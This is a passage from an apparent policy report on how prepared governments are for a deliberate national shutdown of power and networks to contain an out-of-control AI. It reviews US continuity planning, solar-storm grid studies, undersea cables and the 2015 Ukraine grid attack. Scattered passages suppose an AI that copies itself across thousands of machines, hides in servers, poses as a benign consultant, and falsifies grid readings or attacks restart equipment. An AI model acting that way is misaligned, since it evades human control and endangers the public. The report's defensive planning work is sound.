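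Barton Gellman and Susan Schmidt reported in *The Washington Post* in March 2002 that about 100 senior civilian managers had been living and working in rotation at two fortified sites since the September 11 attacks. The White House had expected the arrangement to last days, but it was still running almost six months later. Managers who reached one of the sites found far too few telephone lines, and computers several generations old that could not connect to current government databases. The national grid and the public internet were working throughout. This was the plan's first real test, and its equipment fell short under much easier conditions than a drastic shutdown would create.

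Another event that morning is probably closer to drastic containment. A manager at the Federal Aviation Administration's command centre ordered every aircraft over the United States to land, and about 4,500 did so safely. Harvey and Montgomery (2023), in *After the Attack*, credit exercises that the White House led in the late 1990s with teaching officials how to close the airspace quickly. The order had no precedent, so the exercises had to help people improvise. The response also depended on a manager willing to stop a whole national system within minutes, on incomplete information. But grounding aircraft does far less damage than shutting down networks, and airlines began flying again within days.

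### Audits and the Eagle Horizon exercises

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 34 agency plans in *Continuity of Operations* (2004). The number of functions that agencies called essential ranged from 3 to 399, and a list of 399 does little to set priorities. The plans left out 20 of the 38 programs at those agencies that the White House budget office had earlier identified as having a high impact on the public. An agency could therefore declare itself ready without a plan to maintain the programs people most relied on.

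Those plans dated from 2002, and FEMA's process has become stricter. An interagency board now reviews the functions that agencies put forward as top priorities, and agencies must review their lists every two years. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuity of Operations (COOP) in the Executive Branch* had listed the level at which to set essential functions as a possible concern for Congress. Still, more recent trouble suggests that plans on paper do not always match actual capacity. After a large espionage campaign came to light in 2020, CISA, one of the agencies that would matter most in an AI emergency, did not have enough backup communications, staff or secure space to respond effectively.

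Agencies now report their readiness to FEMA every month and assess themselves every quarter. They exercise each top-priority function every year and their other essential functions every two years. FEMA's evaluators also inspect their records every two years. Many agencies also take part in Eagle Horizon, FEMA's national continuity exercise, and FEMA gathers their findings into an after-action report with a plan for improvements.

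The public can read the rules for these exercises but not the results. FEMA has not disclosed how many agencies met the 12-hour standard, or whether any exercise assumed that commercial power and networks were down across the country for 30 days. Most of the monitoring also relies on agencies' own accounts. More openness is possible. CISA published the *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024) on its exercise in a national series, begun in 2006, in which government and companies practise responding to cyberattacks. However, Cyber Storm doesn't test secret command sites, so CISA had less sensitive information to protect.

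### Why the plans leave most people out

FEMA defines the goal of continuity policy as preserving constitutional government and performing the eight national functions under all conditions. Two of these functions come close to the public's daily needs: protecting the economy and confidence in the financial system, and providing federal services for health, safety and welfare. Even these describe what the federal government does. Petersen (2005), in *Executive Branch Continuity of Operations (COOP)*, describes continuity planning as an organisation's internal effort, which is accurate for most of what FEMA requires.

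The reasons are partly practical. A government can relocate a few thousand officials, but food reaches people through supermarkets, farms and haulage firms, and wages reach them through banks. Representative Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, put the private share of critical infrastructure at 80 percent, quoted in The Record's *Lawmaker slams White House refusal to create plan for economy*. FEMA can't order a supermarket chain to keep 30 days of stock or to train its drivers to work without phones.

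The plans were also written for a nuclear attack on Washington, which would have killed leaders first and might have left most of the country alive with nobody able to command the armed forces. Planners therefore worked hardest on preserving command. Drastic containment would instead leave the leaders safe, and probably still in their offices, while the population lost its supplies.

Continuity programs would still help. Gellman and Schmidt reported that the officials in the bunkers would first have tried to contain disruption to food, water, transport, energy and public order. FEMA lists leading national disaster recovery as one of its essential functions. A surviving government can direct fuel to hospitals, settle disputes between states and tell people what is happening, but it can only distribute what companies and local authorities have stored or can still deliver.

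### Continuity of the economy

Congress tried to fill this gap. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to rethink American cyber defence, proposed a "continuity of the economy" plan in March 2020. Its chairmen wanted the plan partly to deter attackers, who would expect American society to recover quickly. A defence law that took effect on 1 January 2021 required the president to deliver a plan within two years for maintaining and restoring the economy after a severe event, and to update it at least every three years.

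The White House waited a year before giving the job to CISA, which had very little money for it. CISA finished its 29-page report in January 2023, and Congress received it that August. CISA argued that existing authorities and plans already met the requirement, and warned that a separate plan with "a singular economic focus" could create confusion and duplicate them. Garbarino called the response "scary" and said it amounted to telling Congress not to worry.

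CISA's point was reasonable, because a new framework competing with a dozen old ones could do harm in a crisis, but its own analysis of those frameworks weakens the argument. Harvey and Montgomery adapted this list of gaps from CISA's report.

| Existing plan or policy | Gap for restoring the economy |
|---|---|
| National Response Framework, the general plan for disasters | Does not focus on economic recovery, and officials usually apply it to regional or smaller events |
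| Presidential Policy Directive 8, on national preparedness | Does not specifically address economic recovery |
| FEMA's Community Lifelines, categories of vital local services | Cover only incidents with significant effects on life and safety |
| National Essential Functions | Concern only whether the federal executive branch is performing its functions |
| Presidential Policy Directive 41, on cyber incidents | Officials have not tested its approach enough to know whether it would work |
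| List of the most important infrastructure | States take part voluntarily and inconsistently, and the full list is classified |

Montgomery had been the Solarium Commission's executive director, so he was defending his own proposal. He and Harvey still agree with CISA that Washington seems to have most of the emergency powers it would need. They object that nobody is in charge of updating the plans, many of which are about a decade old, and that companies have almost no part in government decisions during a crisis. They would appoint the president's homeland security adviser to lead the work, with a senior industry executive as counterpart. At an event held by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2023), the Washington think tank that published their memo, a speaker warned that officials would also have to work out quickly in what order to restore interdependent systems, most of which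 the government doesn't control.

Two storms show why such a plan would need practice. When Superstorm Sandy reached New York in October 2012, the New York Stock Exchange had never tested its fallback, an electronic-only trading system. Worried about the system and staff safety, the exchange closed for two days. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, card payments failed along with the telecommunications network, and cash machines were offline. Local banks' orders for cash rose 700 percent in the following weeks, and the Federal Reserve flew in banknotes, but washed-out roads and bridges kept the money from some of the places that needed it. Harvey and Montgomery draw on both cases. Maria is more worrying as a guide to a national shutdown, because the cash came from a mainland where these systems still worked.

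The law requires an updated plan every three years. Counting from 2023, one was due in 2026, but none appears to be public. The commission's successor project, CSC 2.0 (2025), found that the share of the commission's 82 recommendations in full effect had fallen in a year from 48 to about 35 percent. The recommendations cover all of American cyber policy, so the decline is weak evidence about this plan in particular, but few of them are likely to have advanced that year.

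The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (June 2026), published a year after its deadline, shifts responsibility away from the federal government. It asks households, as the first line of resilience, to keep basic supplies, states to build their own stockpiles, and industry to remove single points of failure. The federal government would step in for events that no state or company could handle alone. The strategy sets a goal of preserving payments and household credit in a disruption but assigns it no agency, budget or date.

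The White House also wants planners to avoid "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". After the Hugging Face intrusion a month later, officials could argue that losing control of an AI is no longer speculative. They might still see a nationwide shutdown to stop such an AI as extreme, and the strategy leaves that kind of event to the federal government.

### The "black" level

The United States also has a federal plan for cyber emergencies, first issued in 2016 to implement a White House directive of that year on coordinating the response to significant incidents. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2024), which updates it, is still a draft. The plan ranks incidents on a six-level scale, from white for an insignificant event to black for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives, according to Matthews in *US's nationwide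 response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. At the black level, a coordination group would run the federal response. The FBI would pursue the attackers, CISA would help the victims, and intelligence agencies would analyse the threat.

The levels measure how bad an incident is, but don't specify what officials should switch off or how they should supply a city afterwards. An AI that had quietly copied itself into thousands of machines might rate low until it did something harmful, even though containment would work best before then. Colgan and colleagues' fictional hacking agent, for example, looked like a profitable consultant for weeks.

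Drastic containment would produce black-level effects, which the federal cyber plan is meant to end quickly. Officials carrying out a containment order would have to keep services down until neutralization was complete, while states, companies and perhaps other agencies worked to restore them. CISA could add this case to the plan before finishing it, but the update may have to wait. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience* notes that the draft builds on two older directives that the 2025 order put under review.

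### Finland and Estonia

Finland's planning starts with supplies. The National Emergency Supply Agency, founded in 1993, works with more than a thousand companies that the authorities consider critical, including food producers, energy firms and banks. A levy on fuel and electricity, rather than the annual budget, pays for the system. The state aims to hold about five months' normal use of imported fuels and at least six months' grain, and requires drug companies to keep reserves of many medicines. Finland also has shelter space for about 4.8 million of its roughly 5.6 million people. Like its Nordic neighbours, it has been developing backup ways to make payments.

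These stocks would provide food and fuel after the first week, a need that American continuity plans mostly pass over. The system also puts company managers and officials in regular contact before a crisis. But Finland built it for wars and blocked trade, when domestic networks might be damaged but authorities would be trying to keep them running. Grain has to be milled, and mills need power and lorries. The reserves would provide months of supplies only if workers could move them without the usual software.

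Estonia runs most public services online, and in 2007 a wave of cyberattacks disrupted government, bank and news websites. In 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of its most important databases, including the population and land registers, in a data centre there. The site has legal protection like an embassy's, so Luxembourg's authorities may not enter without permission. If a foreign army occupied Estonia, the state could still prove who its citizens were and who owned what.

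Estonia's "data embassy" in Luxembourg would be very useful for recovery after a shutdown, when officials needed a trustworthy version of records that an AI might have altered. It would be of little use during the shutdown, because Estonians could not reach it without networks. In an AI emergency, continuously updated copies could also carry tampered records abroad, and the connected server would give an AI system another place to hide. An older, disconnected copy would be safer, though less current.

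Many governments now talk about involving the whole of society. In Britain, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) has a chapter on this, with sections on companies, volunteers and stress tests. Finland has an advantage because it has paid for such arrangements for decades, which its small size and long border with Russia probably made easier. The American federal government doesn't have a comparable food reserve for its own population.

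### What outsiders can't judge

Some secrecy is sensible, because a published list of bunkers and backup links would help an attacker. But it also hides the legal instruments that a president might use. Since the Eisenhower years, officials have kept draft orders and proclamations, called presidential emergency action documents, ready for signature in an extreme crisis. No current text is public. Records that the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, obtained and described in 2022 suggest that at least one concerned the president's wartime power to close or take over communications facilities. A draft order for shutting down American networks may therefore already exist, which would make the decision quicker than one would expect from the public law. Outsiders cannot tell how far the order would reach, what would end it or whether its drafters considered the effect on food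 and payments.

Outside researchers can't check the assumptions behind the 30-day standard. The unpublished memorandum of January 2025 may have changed the standard, and the classified record of Eagle Horizon may contain evidence that agencies fail to meet it. An outside researcher could make a fair estimate of Finland's grain supply, but nobody without a clearance could estimate how many American agencies are able to work for a month without commercial networks.

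The secrecy of continuity plans could both help and hinder Gruetzemacher's idea of deterring an AI. The AI can't be sure how well a government would cope, which might make it cautious, but it also has no clear evidence that leaders would dare to order a shutdown. Secrecy may protect the plans less well against an AI inside government systems than against a foreign army. One of FEMA's sample entries has an agency's continuity plan stored on paper in a safe at the alternate site and electronically on a server.

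## Space-weather studies: estimates of a long, wide loss of power

A national power cut might last longer than the 30-day standard in American continuity plans. Researchers have studied this possibility most closely for solar storms, which can disturb grids on several continents in one night. Their estimates run from a few hours without power to several years of recovery, mostly because they disagree about transformers, the machines that raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance lines and lower it again near its users. If a storm burned out hundreds of transformers, manufacturers might need years to replace them all, but if the grid shut down before they overheated, operators could probably restart it within days.

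### From a solar eruption to a blackout

The Sun sometimes throws out a coronal mass ejection, a cloud of magnetised gas that can weigh billions of tons. The cloud takes between 14 and 96 hours to reach Earth, according to NERC's *2012 Special Reliability Assessment Interim Report*. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes and enforces reliability rules for the continent's high-voltage grids. A solar flare often accompanies the cloud, and its radiation reaches Earth in about eight minutes, but flares have little effect on power grids.

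When the cloud meets Earth's magnetic field, it strengthens electric currents high in the atmosphere, which can reach millions of amperes. As these currents shift, they change the magnetic field at the ground, which produces an electric field. The strength of that electric field depends largely on latitude and the local rock. It is usually stronger nearer the poles because the atmospheric currents flow mostly around the zones where auroras appear. It is also stronger over rock that conducts electricity poorly.

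A ground field of 5 volts per kilometre along a 200-kilometre power line produces 1,000 volts between the line's ends. The large transformers at each end are usually connected to earth, so the voltage drives a current up through one transformer, along the line, down through the other and back through the ground. If the whole circuit has a resistance of 5 ohms, the current is 200 amperes. This is a geomagnetically induced current, a slowly changing, almost direct current that flows in a long power line during a solar storm.

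The current depends on the line's direction as well as its length. If the field ran at 45 degrees to the line, the current would be about 140 amperes, and a field at right angles to the line would produce almost none. Doubling the line's length would double the voltage but also add resistance, so the current would less than double.

A big transmission line can easily carry an extra 200 amperes, but a storm's current can cause problems in transformers. Grids run on alternating current, which flows back and forth 50 or 60 times a second, while the storm's current may flow in one direction for minutes. A transformer's iron core can hold only so much magnetism, and designers size it for the normal alternating swing. The storm's current shifts that swing to one side, so the core reaches its limit during half of every cycle, which engineers call half-cycle saturation.

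A saturated transformer draws pulses of extra current and consumes a lot of reactive power, the part of an alternating supply that does no useful work but holds up the voltage. The pulses also distort the current on the network, which can make safety switches disconnect the equipment that supplies reactive power, just as the grid needs more of it than usual. This can lead to voltage collapse, in which voltage falls over a wide area, more equipment disconnects, and the grid can go dark within a minute or two.

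Saturation can also overheat a transformer. Magnetism that the core can't hold spreads into nearby steel parts and heats them, and prolonged heat ruins the insulation around the windings. The damage depends on the current's strength and duration, and on the transformer's design and condition. A quick grid collapse might save some transformers, since they stop saturating once the grid has no alternating voltage.

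### The planning benchmark

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, ordered rules for geomagnetic storms in *Reliability Standards for Geomagnetic Disturbances* (2013). Grid companies first had to adopt operating procedures. NERC then wrote a planning standard, TPL-007, and its *Benchmark GMD Event Description* (2016) defines the storm that companies must test their grids against.

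The benchmark stands for a storm expected about once a century. Its reference field is 8 volts per kilometre, for a place at 60 degrees geomagnetic latitude (latitude measured from the magnetic pole) with ground like Quebec's. Planners adjust it for other places with two factors:

E = 8 × α × β volts per kilometre

Here α falls toward the equator, from 1 at 60 degrees latitude to a minimum of 0.1, and β depends on the local ground, ranging from about 0.2 to 1.2 across the United States. At 50 degrees, α is about 0.3, which gives roughly 2.5 volts per kilometre over the reference ground. The 200-kilometre line in the earlier example would carry about 320 amperes at the benchmark's full strength and about 100 amperes at 50 degrees.

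The standard requires a heating study for transformers in which the benchmark storm would drive at least 75 amperes through each phase (one of three separate sets of windings). The example's 200 amperes would split into about 67 per phase, just under that level. NERC's *TPL-007-2* required companies to assess their grids at least every 60 months. Texas RE's *Transmission System Planned Performance For Geomagnetic Disturbance Events* explains that, under the current version, companies must write a corrective plan if their grid fails the test.

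The benchmark of 8 volts per kilometre may be too low. Oughton, Bor and colleagues (2024), in *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling*, estimated that the field at the worst-placed American sites would peak at about 25 volts per kilometre in a 100-year storm and about 32 in a 250-year storm. These figures aren't directly comparable with the benchmark, which averages the field over a wide area, because they are the highest values at any single site. The 250-year estimate also extrapolates far beyond the data, which cover only 39 years of storms. Still, a short line at one of the worst-placed sites could face a much stronger field than the benchmark allows for.

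The way the benchmark varies from place to place has better support. Wilkerson, Weigel and colleagues (2025), in *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States*, compared induced currents at 47 American sites. They found that a straight-line relationship with the latitude and ground factors could estimate the largest current at each site. They had to discard more than 350 of about 400 records collected by grid companies, mostly because the data contained errors or gaps or were too coarse.

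### What past storms did

The largest storm on record came in 1859, before power grids existed. The cloud behind its main phase travelled from the Sun to Earth in 17.6 hours. Telegraph services failed across North America and Europe, and some equipment caught fire. Some operators found they could disconnect their batteries and send messages using the storm's current. People saw auroras as far south as Panama. In May 1921 another great storm blew fuses, damaged apparatus and nearly stopped American telegraph traffic from the Atlantic coast to the Mississippi. Both storms predate modern measurement of ground fields, so anyone simulating a repeat has to reconstruct much of its strength.

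The storm of March 1989 is the best evidence of how space weather affects a modern grid. Quebec's hydroelectric stations sent power south over lines about 1,000 kilometres long, most of them on igneous rock that conducts poorly. At 2:44 a.m. on 13 March, distorted current began to trip the static compensators, which supply reactive power. Seven of them disconnected within 59 seconds, and the grid collapsed 25 seconds later. More than six million people lost power for nine hours.

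NERC found that the damage to Quebec's equipment, including two large transformers at a power station, came from excess voltage as the grid broke apart, not directly from the induced current. Damage to the network cost about 13.2 million Canadian dollars in total. In New Jersey, however, the same storm ruined a transformer at the Salem nuclear plant by overheating it.

In October 2003, a storm drove an estimated 330 amperes through a transformer in southern Sweden. A safety switch there was too sensitive to the distorted current and cut off a line, causing a blackout that lasted between 20 and 50 minutes. The transformer was unharmed.

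The strongest storm since then arrived on 10 May 2024. Induced currents reached 113 amperes in a New Zealand transformer, 50 to 62 amperes in two Russian transformers and about 30 amperes at substations in Mexico, much closer to the equator. In the United States, the best-known economic harm came from satellite navigation errors that disrupted farm work. Grids kept running. New Zealand's operator had switched off some lines as a precaution, deliberately giving up part of the grid to protect the rest.

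Estimates differ on how rare the May 2024 storm was. Wilkerson and colleagues cite an analysis that rates its strength as a one-in-12.5-year event and its duration as a one-in-41-year event. Oughton and colleagues, who looked at electric fields in the ground, place it between the 50-year and 100-year levels. If they are right, the lack of serious disruption is encouraging evidence of the grid's resilience, but if the 12.5-year rating is closer, the storm was a fairly mild test.

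### Would hundreds of transformers fail?

The most alarming figures come from John Kappenman, then an analyst at the consultancy Metatech. He modelled the effect on the modern American grid of a storm like the one in May 1921, which might have driven currents up to ten times as strong as those of 1989. NASA's *Severe Space Weather*, an article about a May 2008 National Academies workshop, reports that in his model the storm put over 350 transformers at risk of lasting damage and cut off electricity to 130 million people. Water distribution would suffer within several hours, and perishable food and medicines would be lost within 12 to 24 hours. Participants also heard an estimate that a severe storm could cost $1 trillion to $2 trillion in the first year, and that recovery could take four to ten years.

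The National Research Council's *Severe Space Weather Events* (2008) records the views of individual participants, not the findings of the Academies. Much of the press missed this distinction, including New Scientist, whose *Space storm alert* attributed to the Academies the claim that a storm could knock out 300 key transformers within about 90 seconds. Kappenman was counting transformers at risk. His model can estimate how much current would flow through them, but whether they would fail also depends on their design and age and on how long the current lasts.

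A NERC task force disagreed in 2012, judging voltage collapse "the far more likely result" of a severe storm and rejecting predictions of mass failure among large transformers. It expected damage mainly among older transformers of certain designs and those near the end of their working lives. After a collapse, operators could restore the system in hours to days. Replacing damaged transformers would take months unless spares were nearby, but losing a few would rarely threaten the wider grid.

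The record mostly supports NERC. Safety equipment set off the blackouts in Quebec and Sweden, and overheating ruined few transformers in 1989. Finnish engineers also fed up to 200 amperes of direct current into a full-size 400-kilovolt transformer, which survived, though parts of it grew hot. That is the same current as in the worked example, but well below what a 1921-type storm might produce in the worst places. A test of one healthy transformer is also weak evidence about thousands of others, some of them decades old.

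No modern grid has faced a storm as strong as those of 1859 or 1921, so NERC's confidence about the extreme cases rests on calculation. NERC also develops its standards with the industry it regulates, which would pay for stronger protection. Voltage collapse looks like the more likely outcome, but the evidence can't rule out a storm that also destroys dozens of transformers.

The insurance market Lloyd's of London took a position between the two in *Solar Storm Risk to the North American Electric Grid* (2013). It estimated that a repeat of the 1859 storm could leave 20 to 40 million people without power for between 16 days and two years, at a cost of $0.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion. The length of the outage would depend largely on how many spare transformers were available. Waiting times for new ones have grown since 2013, partly because new data centres need them.

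### Economic models

Economists have since estimated the cost of a storm, but their estimates differ even more than the engineers' do. Oughton and colleagues compare several earlier studies with their own.

| Place and year of study | What the model assumes | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2017 | Four blackout areas, covering 8 to 66 percent of the population | $6.2 billion to $41.5 billion a day, plus $0.8 billion to $7 billion abroad |
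| Western Europe, 2018 | A storm with two peaks | About €9.3 billion directly, and €787 billion to €1,108 billion through international trade |
| Japan, 2021 | Disruption to electricity, navigation and radio | About $130 million to $160 million a day |
| United States, 2024 | A 250-year storm that harms the grid only by overheating transformers | About $2 billion a day |

The 2017 study assumes a blackout of a chosen size, so it can't be used to judge how likely such a blackout is. The 2024 model, by Oughton and colleagues, estimates the size. It simulates the current in a network of more than 10,000 substations, gives each transformer a chance of failing that rises with the current, and counts the people and businesses that would lose power. It estimates that a 250-year storm would cut power to about 5.7 million people. Kappenman's figure of 130 million is more than 20 times higher.

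Oughton and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because it leaves out voltage collapse, cascading failures and the cost of repairs. NERC considers voltage collapse the most likely outcome, so the model may omit the main cause of a blackout. They also expose every site to its own peak field at the same moment, which pushes the estimate up. They checked the model against currents measured in the Tennessee Valley during the May 2024 storm. The match was moderate at the best site, but at the worst the model did much worse than guessing the average. Their narrow range around $2 billion covers uncertainty in some of the inputs, but not these larger sources of error.

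The total cost of an outage depends mostly on how long it takes to restore power, so the daily figures are of little use without an estimate of duration, which the 2024 model doesn't provide. At the top of the 2017 range, two days without power would cost about $83 billion, and a month would cost more than $1.2 trillion.

Losses also depend on forecasting. Wilkerson and colleagues cite a 2018 British study that estimated losses from a severe storm at £15.9 billion without any forecasting and £2.9 billion with the forecasting Britain had at the time.

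### The British planning scenario

Britain has planned for limited damage. In the government's "reasonable worst case", which the Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed in 2013, a storm would damage about six large transformers in England and Wales and seven in Scotland, and repairs would take weeks to months. Most substations have more than one such transformer, so the engineers expected only about two places on the network to lose their connection, and some local power cuts lasting a few hours.

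This is much closer to NERC's view than to Kappenman's, partly because Britain is small and its network has short lines and many alternative routes. A storm therefore drives less voltage along each line, and operators can send power around a failed transformer. The British figures may not apply to a large country with long lines. They also show that physical damage does not always cause widespread loss of supply, since a grid with spare routes can lose a dozen transformers and keep almost everyone connected.

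### Undersea cables

Abdu Jyothi (2021) warned in *Solar Superstorms* that a storm could also damage undersea cables and divide the internet for months. Induced current can't affect a cable's optical fibres, which carry light. But a long cable also has a copper conductor that powers repeaters, devices that boost the signal every 50 to 150 kilometres. Repeaters run on about 1 ampere. Abdu Jyothi noted that a strong storm can induce 100 to 130 amperes in long conductors and argued that currents on this scale could destroy the repeaters. One failed repeater can disable a whole cable, and a ship may need days or weeks to repair damage at a single point.

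She had no measurements of how often repeaters would fail, so she tried a range of assumed failure rates. If 1 percent failed, with repeaters 150 kilometres apart, about 15 percent of undersea cables would stop working. In her severe case, where repeaters are certain to fail on cables that reach the far north and much less likely to fail near the equator, 43 percent of cables would stop working. The United States would lose its links to Europe, while Singapore would keep several of its links. The results show which routes would be most exposed if repeaters failed, but not whether they would fail.

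In *Solar storms and submarine internet cables* (2022), Castellanos, Conroy and colleagues at Google recorded the supply voltage on four ocean cables for a month and compared it with changes in the magnetic field near the landing points. They also included the 1989 storm, when the voltage on a transatlantic cable rose by about 300 volts. The voltage rose almost in proportion to the magnetic disturbance, whatever the cable's length. They think this is because seawater shields the deep sections, so nearly all the extra voltage arises near the coasts.

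From this they estimated that a storm like that of 1859 would add just under 1,000 volts. One of their Atlantic cables has about 8,600 ohms of resistance in its power conductor, so 1,000 volts would drive only about a tenth of an ampere through it. The same voltage drove 200 amperes through the power line in the earlier example because that circuit had only 5 ohms of resistance. The main weakness in Abdu Jyothi's argument is that currents measured in low-resistance power grids are a poor guide to currents in a thin copper conductor thousands of kilometres long. Each power supply on the cable also had about 6,000 volts in reserve. Castellanos and colleagues conclude that a storm's main threat to the internet is the loss of electricity on land.

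Their estimate also has limits. Google owns and uses undersea cables, most of the storms in the data were small, and only one measurement, from 1989, comes from a large storm. That measurement fell within the range they predicted from the small storms alone.

Other studies have not settled the dispute. *Effects of geomagnetic field perturbations on the power supply* (Mecozzi, 2022) found that some cable power systems are more prone to an outage than others. *Validating SCUBAS Predictions of Geomagnetically Induced Voltage in Submarine Cables* (Chakraborty, Hartinger and colleagues, 2026) tested a model of cable voltages against records from past superstorms. *An investigation of geomagnetic effects on modern submarine cables* (Chakraborty, Boteler and colleagues), which studied the cable between Australia and Japan during the 2024 storms, still calls the vulnerability of modern cables "insufficiently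 quantified". For now, a long failure of the world's cables looks unlikely, but the landing stations would still need power.

### The May 2024 exercise

On 8 and 9 May 2024, officials from more than 35 American departments and agencies rehearsed their response to a severe solar storm, with federal staff in Maryland and regional, state, local and tribal officials in Denver. NASA's *Space Weather Tabletop Exercise After-Action Report* (2025) calls it the first exercise to follow a storm from eruption to recovery. On the second day, forecasters issued a real watch for a severe storm, their first in almost two decades, and the storm arrived the next day.

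The scenario was set in January 2028. Two days after a moderate eruption, the Sun produced a much larger one. The storm disrupted satellites, degrading navigation and communications, and grid operators sent power from the Denver region to the Pacific Northwest, which had begun to lose supply. Officials then learned that the stronger cloud was about 30 minutes away. Forecasters had seen it leave the Sun, but they can't tell how badly a cloud will affect Earth until a spacecraft about 1.5 million kilometres away measures the direction of the cloud's magnetic field. Denver went dark, and the region now needed the power it had been sending away. Inspectors later found physical damage to a transformer that supplied Denver's airport.

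Participants concluded that the United States had no detailed plan naming who would make the final decisions about obtaining and distributing scarce resources. Economic recovery planning has the same gap, although the government had been preparing for a space-weather disaster since at least 2015. Some agencies' continuity plans left out space weather, and the rest were unclear about when a storm would activate them. Few agencies had followed a 2019 instruction to assess their own weak points.

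Officials also struggled to turn the scientific alerts into decisions, and the volume of information overwhelmed some of them after the stronger cloud struck. Emergency managers told the forecasters that they would accept less certainty in exchange for earlier and fuller information. As the real storm approached, the agencies made one immediate improvement by rewriting a daily briefing to describe likely effects instead of solar physics.

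During the exercise, the organisers had a department report that a cyberattack might have caused radio failures, while forecasters attributed them to a flare. Participants recognised that storms can mimic cyberattacks and that an adversary could exploit the confusion, so they recommended a classified exercise on national security. Officials who suspected that an AI system was interfering with communications would face the same difficulty. They should be able to rule out the Sun fairly quickly, since forecasters watch it continuously, but a storm and an attack could happen together.

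The exercise was a weak test of a long outage. Its recovery phase covered only about four days, and the organisers deliberately left out companies and foreign governments. Utilities own most of the equipment that would need repair, and neighbouring countries might compete for the same spare parts.

### What carries over to a deliberate shutdown

Solar storms resemble drastic containment mainly in how large an area they can affect. After an ordinary hurricane, utilities bring in crews and equipment from regions that still have power. A great solar storm could hit those regions on the same night, and a national shutdown certainly would. In the exercise, Denver was short of power that it had sent elsewhere. The same could happen in many places at once if each region made its own arrangements. A shutdown order would need to settle in advance which regions got help first, and someone would need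 the authority to change those priorities.

Spare transformers also matter for a shutdown, though less than for a storm. Switching off a grid step by step shouldn't damage it, but a rushed cut might, since Quebec's transformers failed when the system broke apart suddenly and the voltage surged. Spares would matter most if a government used an electromagnetic pulse, because part of the pulse drives slow currents through long lines much as a solar storm does. The disagreement between Kappenman and NERC would then apply almost directly.

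Power would at first be restored in a similar order in both cases. Operators would have to restart a dead grid from generators that need no outside power (a black start), then reconnect hospitals, water pumps and telephone exchanges in small steps while keeping supply and demand in balance. They would also need to inspect equipment that might be damaged, as Denver's officials did. This work is slower when many areas lose power at once, because crews and replacement parts are scarce everywhere.

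Storms also give some warning, usually a day or more, so officials could fill fuel tanks, recall staff and cancel flights even if they learned the storm's true strength only half an hour before it struck. In an AI emergency the government would choose the moment of the shutdown, but giving the public days to prepare would also warn the AI, which could use the time to copy itself elsewhere or attack equipment needed for the restart. Preparations that take days would therefore have to happen long before anybody knew of an emergency.

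The most important difference between a storm and a shutdown is that a storm ends by itself. The worst disturbance usually passes within a day or two, and then every operator tries to restore power as fast as possible. NERC's estimate of hours to days depends on this. After a shutdown, operators would have to wait until the authorities had finished neutralization, which could take weeks even if every transformer were undamaged. The finding that most transformers would probably survive is therefore much more reassuring for a storm than for a shutdown. With working transformers, the grid could come back quickly once someone gave the order, but the timing of that order would still be uncertain.

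Unlike a storm, an adversarial AI could also target the most valuable transformers, falsify control-room readings, or wait until crews have reconnected a region before striking again. Because a storm does none of this, planners can trust their instruments once they have checked them, and they can publish a restoration plan without giving an attacker useful information. Operators facing an adversarial AI would have to check whether their control systems were still trustworthy before using them to restart the grid, and they might have to work without them.

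## Blackouts and the loss of grid control

Utilities have some experience of working without trustworthy control systems. Ukrainian engineers ran their local networks by hand after attackers took over the computers, and in 2025 Spanish and Portuguese operators restarted their grids after a total collapse. Researchers have used other outages, some much longer, to estimate how many people die when the power stays off.

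### Balancing a grid, with and without computers

A grid's wires store no electricity, so any mismatch between supply and demand shows up at once in its frequency. All the large generators on a grid turn in step, at a speed that gives 50 cycles a second (50 hertz) in Europe and 60 in North America. If demand exceeds supply, the generators make up the difference from the energy of their own rotation and slow down. The frequency then falls at this rate:

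rate = f × P / (2 × E) hertz per second

Here f is the normal frequency, P is the missing supply in gigawatts and E is the energy stored in the rotating machines, in gigawatt-seconds. If a 50-hertz grid with 150 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy suddenly loses 3 gigawatts of supply, its frequency drops by half a hertz every second. Generators in Spain have to stay connected only down to 47.5 hertz, which this grid would reach in five seconds at that rate.

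People can't react that fast, so automatic devices handle the first seconds. Governors at power stations measure the frequency and adjust the turbines, and relays at substations cut off blocks of customers if it falls too far. Neither needs a telephone line or a central computer. Software in the control room then sends instructions to selected power stations to bring the frequency back to normal, while staff arrange supply for the next hour.

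A grid can therefore run for a while without its central computers, but its operators may not notice problems as they develop. On 14 August 2003, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, and staff didn't realise for almost an hour and a half. The joint US-Canadian inquiry found that they missed the loss of several major power lines in that time. Less than two hours after the alarms failed, cascading failures cut power to about 50 million people in the two countries.

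Before digital control systems, dispatchers ran large grids by telephone. One big power station held the frequency steady, and the others changed their output when the dispatcher called. Operators could probably still do this if they had enough staff and kept more spare capacity running. But modern grids depend on thousands of wind and solar sites, most of them unstaffed. In parts of Spain, dozens of plants with different owners share one private connection to the grid, and an outside contractor often operates it. After the 2025 blackout, some of the companies that own these connections couldn't collect the data investigators asked for, according to a government committee's report published by La Moncloa, the Spanish prime minister's office.

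### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. They had entered the networks months earlier through infected email attachments and stolen staff passwords. Operators at one company watched a cursor move across a screen as the attackers opened circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines. About 225,000 customers lost power.

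*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) describes how the attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They wiped computers and overwrote the software in the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the control room could no longer close the breakers remotely. They tampered with the backup power supplies and flooded a call centre with calls, so customers had trouble reporting the outage.

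Staff went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. Switching by hand is simple but slow. A dispatcher reads an instruction over the phone or radio, and an engineer at the substation repeats it, checks the meters and operates the breaker from a local panel. The order matters because connecting two parts of a grid that are out of sync can wreck equipment. Batteries at the substation power the breakers and the relays that detect faults. Manual operation therefore depends on trained people, transport, some form of communication and charged batteries.

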